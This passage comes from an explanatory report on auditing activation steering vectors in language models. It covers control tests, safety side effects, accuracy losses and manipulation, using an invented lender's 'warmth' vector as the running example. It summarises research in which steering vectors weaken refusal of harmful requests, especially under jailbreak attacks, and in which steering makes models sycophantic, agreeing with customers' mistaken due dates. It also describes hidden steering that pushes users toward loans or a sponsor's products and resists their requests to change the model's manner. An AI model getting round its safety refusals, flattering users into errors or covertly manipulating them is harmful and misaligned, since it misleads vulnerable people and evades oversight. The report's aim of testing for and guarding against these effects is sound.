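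The pass rule, or gate, was strict. The vector had to beat each family both on its mean effect and on its seventh-smallest effect among the 128 items, which roughly marks the worst 5%. Luo and colleagues fixed the gate and the 1% significance level before they looked at the results. They calculated the p-value as

p = (1 + controls that did at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

If none of 320 controls matches the vector, p is 1/321, or 0.0031. Correcting for three families multiplies this by three, giving 0.0093, just below the 1% threshold. With 100 controls per family, the lowest possible corrected value is 3/101, or 0.030, so no vector could pass at the 1% level. An auditor should therefore check that there are enough controls for a vector to pass at the stated significance level.

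The vector beat every fully random direction and every direction from the main lines of variation on mean effect. But four of the 320 shuffled directions beat it, giving p = 5/321, or 0.0156, so the vector failed the mean-effect part of the gate. It also failed the part based on the seventh-smallest effect, against all three families. That effect was −1.5, so at least seven items moved substantially the wrong way. The vector therefore failed the gate overall.

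The vector failed the gate but still had an effect. Its mean effect was +4.23, and reversing it gave −3.90, so the direction clearly mattered. Fully random directions averaged 1.12, about a quarter of the vector's effect, and an auditor who compared the vector only with the unsteered model would have credited that quarter to the concept. Luo and colleagues say they don't know how sensitive the worst-case part of the gate is, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof.

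The shuffled directions were hard to beat because many of them still resembled the real vector. Suppose four example pairs all have the same difference, (0, 2, −2). Swapping the sides of one pair reduces the average to (0, 1, −1), and rescaling this to the required dose restores the original vector. In Luo and colleagues' audit, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). All four that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the p-value, so that readers can see how different the controls were from the real vector.

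To check whether any vector could pass the gate, Luo and colleagues later tested vectors with other aims. Vectors that made a model continue English text in French passed in both models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to make text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes held under a stricter analysis that allowed a small departure from the assumptions behind the shuffled controls.

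Raj's averages look more favourable, with effects of 12.4 percentage points for the real vectors and close to zero for all three kinds of control. But the average of the shuffled controls is a weak comparison, since roughly as many of them point against the real vector as along it. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled controls in only 72.5% of settings. Raj used just 20 controls of each kind per setting and treats this figure as descriptive.

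### Reversing the situation

A vector can also raise the intended score by changing a broader behavior than the one intended. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user gets it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, which is the number a developer would normally report. In three of them, it also lowered the score on prompts where the user was right, and the drop exceeded the margin the researchers had set in advance. In those three cases, steering may simply have made the model more likely to disagree with the user.

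The lender needs a similar check because its first warmth vector partly represented granting requests. Half of the test messages should ask for something the lender must refuse. If replies become warmer only for the other half, the vector may still be pushing the assistant to grant requests.

| Control | What the lender runs | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero strength | The steering code with the strength set to 0 | The serving setup changed the replies |
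| Random direction | Random vectors with the same KL divergence | Any equally large disturbance would do |
| Shuffled pairs | Vectors built after randomly swapping warm and plain replies | The method of construction caused the effect, whatever the labels |
| Reversed vector | The warmth vector with its sign changed | A push either way makes replies warmer |
| Reversed situation | Requests to grant and requests to refuse | The vector produces agreement and not warmth |
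| Plain prompt | "Be warm and patient", or a better instruction | A visible instruction would do as well |

Passing all of these checks wouldn't prove that the vector represents warmth inside the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors can produce indistinguishable behaviour. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, checked whether steering vectors for 950 concepts contained the matching features found by sparse autoencoders, and found them at most 0.4% of the time. The features may be imperfect labels, so this is only indirect evidence about the vectors. Even so, the lender should say that its vector makes replies warmer, not that it has "increased the model's empathy".

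### Comparing the vector with a plain prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No activation steering method surpassed the prompt baseline in expressing the target concept without also causing greater side effects overall. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which strong enough steering could surpass prompting on written answers but reduced the quality of the text.

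Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a possible explanation. When they measured how a prompt changes a model's activations, they found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A standard steering vector applies the same strength at every token. They trained a version that sets the strength separately for each token, and it compared favourably with prompting on two of their three benchmarks. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting remained strongest on AxBench, but a new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Whether prompting or steering works better therefore depends on the behaviour and the method, so the lender has to run its own comparison.

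How steering compares with prompting also depends on the size of the model. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Llama model wrote summaries with an average sentiment score of −0.08 under a neutral prompt. An encouraging prompt raised the score to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective. Combining them worked best. With a suitable prompt, a Gemma model needed a strength of only 0.5 to shift sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. The lender should therefore test the model with neither method, with each alone and with both, because a prompt might let it use a much weaker vector.

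The comparison is fair only if the engineers put real effort into the prompt. They could write several instructions, choose the one that works best on the messages they used to set the steering strength, and then leave it unchanged. For the claim about long chats, they should also test repeating the instruction every few turns, which is an easy remedy if the prompt's effect fades.

### Judging whole replies

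Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions because a program can score them easily. But a customer reads a whole reply, and an effect on one answer token may fade or become a different effect over several paragraphs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also points out that steering in deployment must hold across the full response.

Raj also tested the frozen settings for three behaviours on written answers. Steering changed sycophancy as intended: on a scale from 0 to 4, it averaged 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered 2.62. Steering in either direction raised hallucination, the invention of false information, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Multiple-choice results alone would have suggested control in both directions. The test used only 24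 prompts per behaviour, and a language model scored the answers without a check against human ratings.

When Luo and colleagues used human raters, the ranking of their models changed. On multiple-choice scores, only Qwen had passed the test with mistaken and correct users, while DeepSeek had seemed merely to oppose the user. But in written answers to mistaken users, the share with the correct fact rose by 17.2 percentage points in DeepSeek and by only 1.6 in Qwen, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence covers just 64 facts, and almost all the answers were cut off at 64 tokens, so it doesn't extend to long replies.

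Braun and colleagues' summarisation study, published in the Findings of EACL 2026, shows how steering degrades longer text. They steered 13 models from three families on informal chats, news articles and scientific papers, with strengths from −5 to 5. Steering could control topic, sentiment and readability, but once the strength exceeded 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models, though less in the larger ones. At first the summaries contained invented facts that fitted the steering, such as good news to support a positive tone. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering direction.

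The invented facts are a more serious problem for the lender than gibberish, because a friendly reply about a nonexistent fee waiver is harder to spot. Warmth could encourage such inventions, as positive sentiment did, although nobody appears to have tested this for a lender's assistant.

Moderate steering doesn't always damage text. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a method that chooses which layer to steer for each input. At its standard strength, the method caused no meaningful loss of fluency or coherence in two sets of written answers, according to ratings by GPT-5.5. But fluent text can contain invented facts, so raters need to check accuracy too.

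Automatic judges also need testing. Luo and colleagues had required their judge, a Gemma model, to score at least 0.80 for agreement with human raters on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.562, so they treated its 246,528 labels as exploratory. If the lender uses a language model to rate warmth, it should set the required level of agreement in advance and first have people rate a sample of the same replies, including some to customers in difficulty.

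### How much a test without failures proves

Suppose the lender runs 300 chats with steering on, and none of them ends in gibberish or an unfinished reply. The failure rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

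The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. If each of the lender's 40,000 monthly customers has one chat, that rate would mean about 400 failures a month. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten replies to each of 30 messages are not 300 independent trials, because replies to the same message tend to fail together. Failures can also cluster in one setting. In Raj's written tests, 12 of 288 comparisons, or about 4%, contained a reply that never finished. All 12 came from one model, and seven of them occurred in the 24 prompts where Raj steered that model against refusal, a failure rate of 29%. The lender should calculate a separate bound for the 15% of its users who are behind on their payments. If 45 of the 300 chats involve them,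 the upper bound for that group is about 6%.

### What an auditor should require

Before accepting the lender's claim, an auditor should ask for the dated pass criteria and evidence that the engineers wrote them before the final test. The vector's hash, the model version and the steering strength in the test report must match those in the intervention record. The auditor also needs the score for each message at each strength, because a table of averages could hide the 30 colder replies.

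The report should include results for the controls and the best plain prompt, tested on the same messages. Scores should be based on complete replies, and the report should show how closely any automatic scores matched human ones. Wherever it reports no failures, it should give an upper bound on the failure rate. The lender should also hand over failed and abandoned runs, as Luo and colleagues did in their audit, because a vector that passed is much weaker evidence if the engineer tried 20 and reported only that one than if the engineer tried no others.

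For a mild change of tone, a few dozen random vectors, a good prompt and careful human ratings may be enough. The auditor should ask for the stricter design, with 960 control directions, when the lender claims that its vector acts on one specific behaviour, or when customers could lose money if it doesn't. With either design, the auditor should choose some of the test messages, rerun them on the deployed system, and accept the claim only for the model version, steering strengths and kinds of message that the lender tested.

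## Testing for side effects on safety, fairness and honesty

The lender's warmth vector could pass every test of warmth and still make the assistant less accurate, less honest or less safe. Researchers have measured such side effects in open-weight models, and some of the largest came from vectors intended for harmless purposes.

### Why steering one behaviour changes others

A model has to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so the directions for different behaviours can't all be at right angles to each other. A push along one can therefore also move the activation along others. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions u and v overlap:

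cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u·v is the dot product and |u| is the length of u. A negative result means that pushing along one direction partly pushes against the other.

In the three-number example, the warmth vector was v = (0, 2, −2). Suppose the model's refusal direction is r = (0, 0, 1). The dot product is −2 and the lengths are about 2.83 and 1, so the cosine is about −0.71, and adding warmth reduces an activation's component along r. Suppose the model refuses whenever that component is more than 0.5. A fraudulent request produces the activation (2, 1, 1), whose component along r is 1, so the model refuses. Steering at strength 0.5 changes the activation to (2, 2, 0), whose component along r is 0, so the model answers.

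Overlaps in real models are usually much smaller. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, so even −0.2 would be a substantial overlap. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) regard the crowding of concepts into too few dimensions as the simplest explanation for the side effects they measured, but they call it a hypothesis. The evidence for refusal is more direct because researchers can estimate its direction and compare it with a steering vector.

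### Weaker refusal of harmful requests

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made this comparison in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of which explicitly concerns refusal. They sent each steered model 100 harmful requests, both as written and combined with simple published attacks, and counted the unsafe answers.

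Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the change was usually below 15 points, but steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its unsafe answers from 4% to 42%. Combining that steering with a simple attack raised them to 80%. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering towards openness generally weakened refusal, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems strengthened it.

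Cosine similarity was a better guide. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% or more of the variation in its effect on unsafe answers, but it explained only 2% in the 3-billion-parameter model. These figures come from the attack that showed the clearest effect, so the relationship may be weaker in other conditions.

Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the larger models, this reduced the effect on safety by only about 15% to 25%, so the overlap was not the whole cause. This is possibly because refusal depends on several directions, and a vector that overlaps with the known one tends to overlap with the others. Later layers may also recreate the removed part. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) reports that steering in even random directions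 could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. Behavioural tests are therefore still needed when a vector has a low cosine with the refusal direction.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a company might deploy. One was meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests, and it cut such refusals from 18% to 1% on one model. Another was meant to make a model write in JSON, a structured data format, and it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on a different model.

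Both vectors also weakened refusal of harmful requests. On 400 direct requests, without an attack, the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, although a data format has no obvious connection with safety. With an automated attack, the compliance vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 77% to 95%. Tests with two other attacks also found increases, but each used only 50 requests. A rise from 10% to 20% in those tests means five more harmful answers, which could be due to chance.

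The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* also covers vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning, and reports attack success rates above 80% on standard benchmarks. The compliance vector is the closest comparison for the lender, because the lender's first warmth vector partly represented granting requests.

Steering can also make a model refuse too much. One vector that Li and colleagues tested, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, overlapped positively with the refusal direction. It made the model more resistant to attacks but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A lender's assistant with this problem could refuse to explain what happens after a missed payment because the question resembles a harmful request.

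### Flattery, political views and bias

*SteeringSafety* covers a wider range of behaviour. Siu and colleagues steered three open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with five methods. Two of the methods remove a difference-of-means direction or shift activations along it, and another adds such a direction. The other two add a direction found by principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the data. The researchers aimed to suppress refusal, reduce invented information or reduce bias. After each intervention, they measured the other behaviours, including flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning, across 18 datasets.

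They summarised the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

E = √( (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n )

Each d is the change in one score that the steering was not meant to affect. If three such scores stay the same and the fourth moves by 20 points, E is √(400/4), or 10. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight but removes the sign, so improvements and declines count alike. An auditor should ask for the separate scores as well as E.

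Social behaviours worsened most, with declines of up to 76%. These include flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Commonsense moral judgement fell by up to 26% when the steering suppressed refusal. These are worst cases, and the average entanglement in the most affected categories was a little over 10% for Llama and about 5% for the other two models. A lender would be unlikely to suppress refusal on purpose, so the results for well-meant steering are more relevant to it.

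Some side effects of steering are hard to predict from its purpose. Steering against invented information changed how often models agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning statements, with shifts ranging from 28% towards the left to 25% towards the right. When the aim was to stop models contradicting a text they had been given, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect bias score, but it changed how often two of the models invented information. In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could increase another.

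Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. A deployer that checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed all of this.

A successful result on the target behaviour can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, making unrelated behaviours harder to separate.

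Assistants normally run on fine-tuned models, so a result from the pretrained version of the same model is weak evidence about them. If the lender steered against stereotypes about older borrowers, its assistant might stop mentioning pensions as income, which could improve its bias score but make its advice to pensioners worse. Testers should therefore count stereotyped replies and useful replies separately.

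### Warmth and wrong answers

The best evidence on warmth comes from a training study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers had each reply in 3,667 pairs of user messages and model replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on these pairs, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

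Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points across questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so for some tasks this was a large relative increase. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question.

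Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models' replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so neither capability benchmarks nor refusal tests would have revealed the errors.

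The study did not test activation steering, but it did test prompts, which also leave the weights unchanged. Telling two of the models to be warm also raised their errors, though less than training did and less consistently. The effect therefore doesn't require a change of weights, so a warmth vector could plausibly have it too. Flattery is also among the behaviours that steering disturbed most in *SteeringSafety*. However, a weak vector at one layer may change a model much less than training on thousands of examples, and the evidence doesn't show how much less.

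The lender can't assume that its rewritten example pairs solve the problem, because Ibrahim and colleagues also kept the content of each reply the same and their warm models still made more mistakes. The result for sad users is particularly worrying here because the lender's assistant talks to people about debts.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, several of them released in 2023 or 2024. Frontier systems are much larger and have had more safety training. Many services built on them also screen requests and replies with separate classifiers, which steering doesn't change. The percentages above therefore don't predict steering's effects in a current frontier product.

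Larger models don't necessarily show smaller effects. In the Qwen family, Li and colleagues found that the relationship between cosine and unsafe answers grew steeper with model size. A 0.1 decrease in cosine went with a rise in unsafe answers of about 12.5 points per unit of steering strength in the 7-billion-parameter model and 19.3 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. Part of this difference may be a measurement artefact, because the same strength can be a bigger push in one model than in another. Li and Kasneci later trained their remedy for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at half the usual strength because its activations were larger.

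Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern of side effects in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, a narrow range of sizes. The warmth study included GPT-4o, a leading commercial model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and found that the model's errors rose too. These results show that an operator of a frontier system has to look for side effects, but not how large they would be. Only the companies that run closed models can measure the size of the effects in those models.

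None of this helps the lender, whose open-weight model is of the kind that the researchers tested.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to reject settings that change the model's outputs too much. Siu and colleagues measured KL divergence, which tracks changes in output probabilities, on ordinary instructions and discarded any combination of layer and strength that pushed it above 0.1. Without this limit, steering often became more effective at suppressing refusal or reducing invented information, but the side effects more than doubled in many cases.

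They also tried conditional steering in place of the limit. For suppressing refusal, it was as effective as unrestricted steering and had side effects nearly as small as those under the limit. It worked less well against bias because the detector confused bias prompts with ordinary ones, so the model was steered when it should not have been. Even with a detector, steering Llama to stick to a given text made it more biased, less moral and partly willing to answer harmful requests.

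The most thoroughly tested remedy for weakened refusal is the one in Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* Both researchers had worked on the safety-pitfalls study, where removing the known refusal direction from a vector did too little. They now had an algorithm search for a better direction to remove. If r has length one, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (r·v) r

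With r = (0, 0, 1), the example vector (0, 2, −2) becomes (0, 2, 0). At strength 0.5, the fraudulent request's activation then changes from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 1). Its component along r is still 1, and the model refuses.

The algorithm chooses r by minimising

L_safety + λ₁ (L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂ (L_refusal − ε₂)

L_safety measures how much less likely the steered model is than the original to use refusal words in response to a harmful request. L_effect measures how far the corrected vector departs from the original steering, and L_refusal measures extra refusals of harmless requests. The limits ε₁ and ε₂ set how much departure and how many extra refusals the engineers will tolerate. Whenever the search exceeds a limit, the algorithm raises the corresponding weight, λ₁ or λ₂, so that the limit counts more in the next steps.

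Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, across seven conditions with and without attacks.

| | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
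| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average, depending on the model. The method also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the search. However, the models refused slightly more harmless requests that sound dangerous, with a rise of up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vector. Both limits were necessary. In one test without them, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose by 50 percentage points.

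These are good results, though they come from three models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly from vectors with a known safety problem. The method also protects only refusal. A model steered with a corrected warmth vector could decline every fraudulent application and still give a worried customer the wrong due date. Xiong and colleagues ran a preliminary test of a simpler remedy, in which they included harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector. This reduced the safety loss and preserved the benefit, but they present it as a starting point for better designs. Deployers have to test a corrected vector as they would a new one, whichever remedy they use.

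### A minimum test battery

Each test in the proposed battery below is based on a problem that appeared in the experiments. The tests are paired and run at every steering strength that customers will receive, with the best plain prompt as a further comparison.

| Area | What the testers send | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Fraud and other misuse likely in this product, plus a public benchmark with and without standard attacks | Unsafe answers |
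| Harmless requests that sound alarming | Questions about missed payments, disputes or bankruptcy | False refusals |
| Accuracy | Questions with a known answer about fees, rates and dates | Wrong answers |
| Mistaken customers | The same questions with a false belief added, in a calm and in a distressed version | Replies that agree with the mistake |
| Equal treatment | Identical requests that differ only in a name, age, disability or style of writing | Differences in facts, options offered and refusals |
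| Social behaviour | Requests for advice or a recommendation | Flattery, favouritism towards the lender's products and needless prolonging |
| General ability and opinions | A reasoning benchmark and a set of political and moral statements | Any change from the unsteered model |

The assistant's social behaviour can also affect what customers believe and choose, so testers should measure its effects on people as well as examine its replies. If the product lets the assistant take actions, such as changing a payment date, testers should check those too.

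For the lender, the user groups should include customers behind on their payments, older customers, people who make many spelling mistakes and people who mention illness or distress. The testers then compare how much steering changed the results in each group. Suppose steering raises the error rate from 4% to 5% for most customers and from 6% to 11% for those behind on their payments. The assistant already made more errors with customers who were behind, and steering widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 6.

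The testers should run the battery in every language the product supports. Shnaidman and colleagues studied a refusal direction that worked in both English and Chinese within one model, so a vector built from English examples may well act in other languages, though its side effects there may differ. Fluent speakers should check translated prompts, because a clumsy translation can itself cause a wrong answer or a refusal. They should also write some prompts from scratch, because customers phrase things differently from translators.

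A test set needs enough prompts from each small group. If 15% of 1,000 test messages come from customers in arrears, that group has only 150, and steering will change perhaps ten of the answers. If seven become wrong and three become right, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.34 under an exact test, so the lender would learn very little about how steering affects the customers it most needs to protect.

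### The lender's test for wrong answers

The lender therefore collects 1,000 messages with known answers, 500 from customers in arrears and 500 from other customers. The results below are invented. Graders who don't know which replies are steered mark each one right or wrong. They mark 40 replies wrong without steering and 65 with it.

| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
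| Right without steering | 915 | 45 |
| Wrong without steering | 20 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the 65 answers that changed. If steering had no overall effect on accuracy, an answer would be as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the two counts would be about equal. With b answers that became wrong and c that became right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 20)² / (45 + 20) = 625 / 65 ≈ 9.6

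If steering made no difference, the probability of a statistic this large would be about 0.002. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 40 with 65 would give about 0.012, so pairing makes the evidence stronger.

A full battery involves many such comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance. Even if steering changes nothing, 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. A simple correction divides 0.05 by 20, giving a threshold of 0.0025, and the lender's result remains significant.

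If the 65 changes had split almost evenly, the lender still could not have concluded that steering was harmless. The 95% interval for the change in the error rate would have extended about 1.6 points in each direction, so the test couldn't have excluded one extra mistake in every 100 answers. Excluding that would take about 2,500 messages. Before the test, the lender should choose the largest increase it will tolerate, and it should approve the steering only if the whole interval lies below that limit. The actual result was an increase of 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.1.

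More importantly, the loss of accuracy fell mostly on customers in arrears. Among them, 33 answers became wrong and 10 became right (McNemar's statistic = 529/43, or about 12.3, p < 0.001). Among the other customers, 12 became wrong and 10 became right, a difference well within chance.

Half of the lender's test messages came from customers in arrears, who make up only 15% of its users, so it has to weight the results by the real size of each group to estimate the effect on customers. The error rate rose by 23 in 500, or 4.6 points, for customers in arrears, and by 2 in 500, or 0.4 points, for the others. If each customer asks one such question a month, that means about 276 extra wrong answers a month among the 6,000 customers in arrears and 136 among the other 34,000, or about 412 in total. Applying the test's overall increase of 2.5 points to all 40,000 customers would have given 1,000,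 more than twice the correct total, and hidden that two thirds of the extra wrong answers go to the smaller group.

The engineers read the 33 new errors and find that in 21 of them, the customer gave a wrong due date and the assistant agreed. According to the intervention record, steering must not change what replies state about fees, dates or loans, so the vector fails its stated purpose even if the replies are warm. The engineers can lower the strength, rebuild the vector with examples of warm replies that correct a mistake, or go back to a prompt. They need to test any of these on new messages because they have already studied the old ones. A prompt has to pass the same test, since prompting for warmth also led to more mistakes in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

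## Judging whether steering manipulates users

The lender could correct every wrong due date and still influence its customers unfairly. A warm, accurate assistant might lead someone to take out a loan they would otherwise have refused. Whether that is manipulation depends on how the assistant affects the decision, so an auditor needs a working definition of manipulation and evidence about both the replies and the people who read them.

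### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sets out the main accounts and the objections to each.

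According to one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The standard example would be a subliminal advertisement, if it worked as well as people once feared. Taken literally, this account excludes guilt trips, flattery and exaggerated sales claims, because they all work through the target's thinking. If the account is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it includes dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulation.

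Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It covers misdirection and framing but leaves out nagging, which is a common example of manipulation. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential and considers the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts seriously undermined by counterexamples. It finds fault with the trickery account too. Trickery doesn't explain nagging or emotional blackmail, which work by pressure. In 1978 Rudinow therefore defined manipulation as influencing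 someone either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator carelessly chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This account applies well to companies. A lender that tries ten steering vectors and keeps the one that sells the most loans may not intend to deceive anybody, but it still fits Klenk's description if it doesn't care whether the steered model gives borrowers a reason to take the loan.

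Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompts the accusation of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. An auditor can do this without settling the philosophical dispute.

### Three cases

A steering vector changes a model's activations and has no direct effect on anyone's mind, so an auditor has to apply these accounts to the model's replies and to how people respond to them.

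A crisis service might steer its assistant towards calm, so that someone who writes in a panic receives steady, unhurried replies. The steering doesn't bypass the person's reason, and may help them think. They are vulnerable, but the service isn't using their vulnerability to get anything from them. The calm is appropriate for someone whose panic is out of proportion to the danger, but it would be trickery for someone with an intruder at the door. Only the hidden-influence account clearly counts this steering as manipulation, and that account seems too strict, because human call handlers also learn to sound calm and don't announce it.

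Even if steering towards calm is manipulation, it may be justified. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. A common view is that it is presumptively wrong, but that a serious enough reason can outweigh this presumption. On that view, the service should still prefer an equally effective method that doesn't manipulate users, if one exists.

The lender's ordinary warmth is like a polite bank clerk's and would be acceptable under most accounts of manipulation. It becomes trickery if the friendly tone leads customers to believe that the assistant is on their side or that a loan suits them. The marketing department's proposal to use extra warmth on customers with money worries is much harder to defend. It closely fits Rudinow's definition of manipulation, because the lender would be using those worries to sell refinancing.

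In the third case, steering pushes a shopping assistant towards a sponsor's product. A user who asks for the best option assumes that the answer reflects their needs. The steering is hidden and gives the user a false belief about why the assistant recommends the product. But the user still compares the products and makes a choice, so the steering would not count as manipulation under a strict version of the bypassing account. An auditor who relied on that version would pass this case, even though it is the worst of the three.

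Based on the other accounts, an auditor can measure whether steering leaves users with false beliefs, whether it influences vulnerable users more than others, and whether users would change their decisions if they knew about the steering.

### What steering adds to ordinary persuasion

Steering adds no instruction to the prompt, so even the full request log of the steered shopping assistant would contain only the user's question and an enthusiastic answer.

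Steering also applies the same influence in every conversation. Human sales staff differ, and some of them will refuse to press a customer who is obviously struggling. If the lender's vector raised loan take-up by one percentage point among its 40,000 monthly customers, 400 more people would borrow each month, and none of their transcripts need look unusual. (These and all the lender's other numbers in this section are invented.)

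Conditional steering can change an assistant's behavior when a user is in a particular state, such as anxiety, and is least likely to notice the change.

A steered model can also be harder for the user to redirect than a prompted one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked a model halfway through a chat to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The researchers ran this test at a steering strength of 1.5 in either direction, which is higher than in their main trials, so weaker steering may be easier to override. This stability is useful in an experiment because participants can't undo the treatment, but in a deployed product it takes control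 away from a customer who has asked the assistant to stop being chummy and just give the figures.

One objection is that training and system prompts do the same things as steering. Developers train assistants to be friendly, and that training also affects every conversation without leaving an instruction in the transcript. A prompt can tell a model to mention refinancing whenever a customer sounds worried. If a prompt and a steering vector produced identical replies, it would be odd to call only one of them manipulative.

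The objection is right that the method doesn't change the ethics of the influence itself. A harmless tone is still harmless when an engineer produces it with a steering vector. An auditor should therefore apply the same ethical test to all three methods, but look for different evidence when auditing steering, because it is harder to discover and attribute.

### What happens to people who talk to a steered model

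Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, appear to have run the only published trials of how steering affects people. They trained a vector for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which is broader than warmth and includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added it to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B at one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very sociable).

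In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined the steering strength, whether the conversations concerned personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered a survey.

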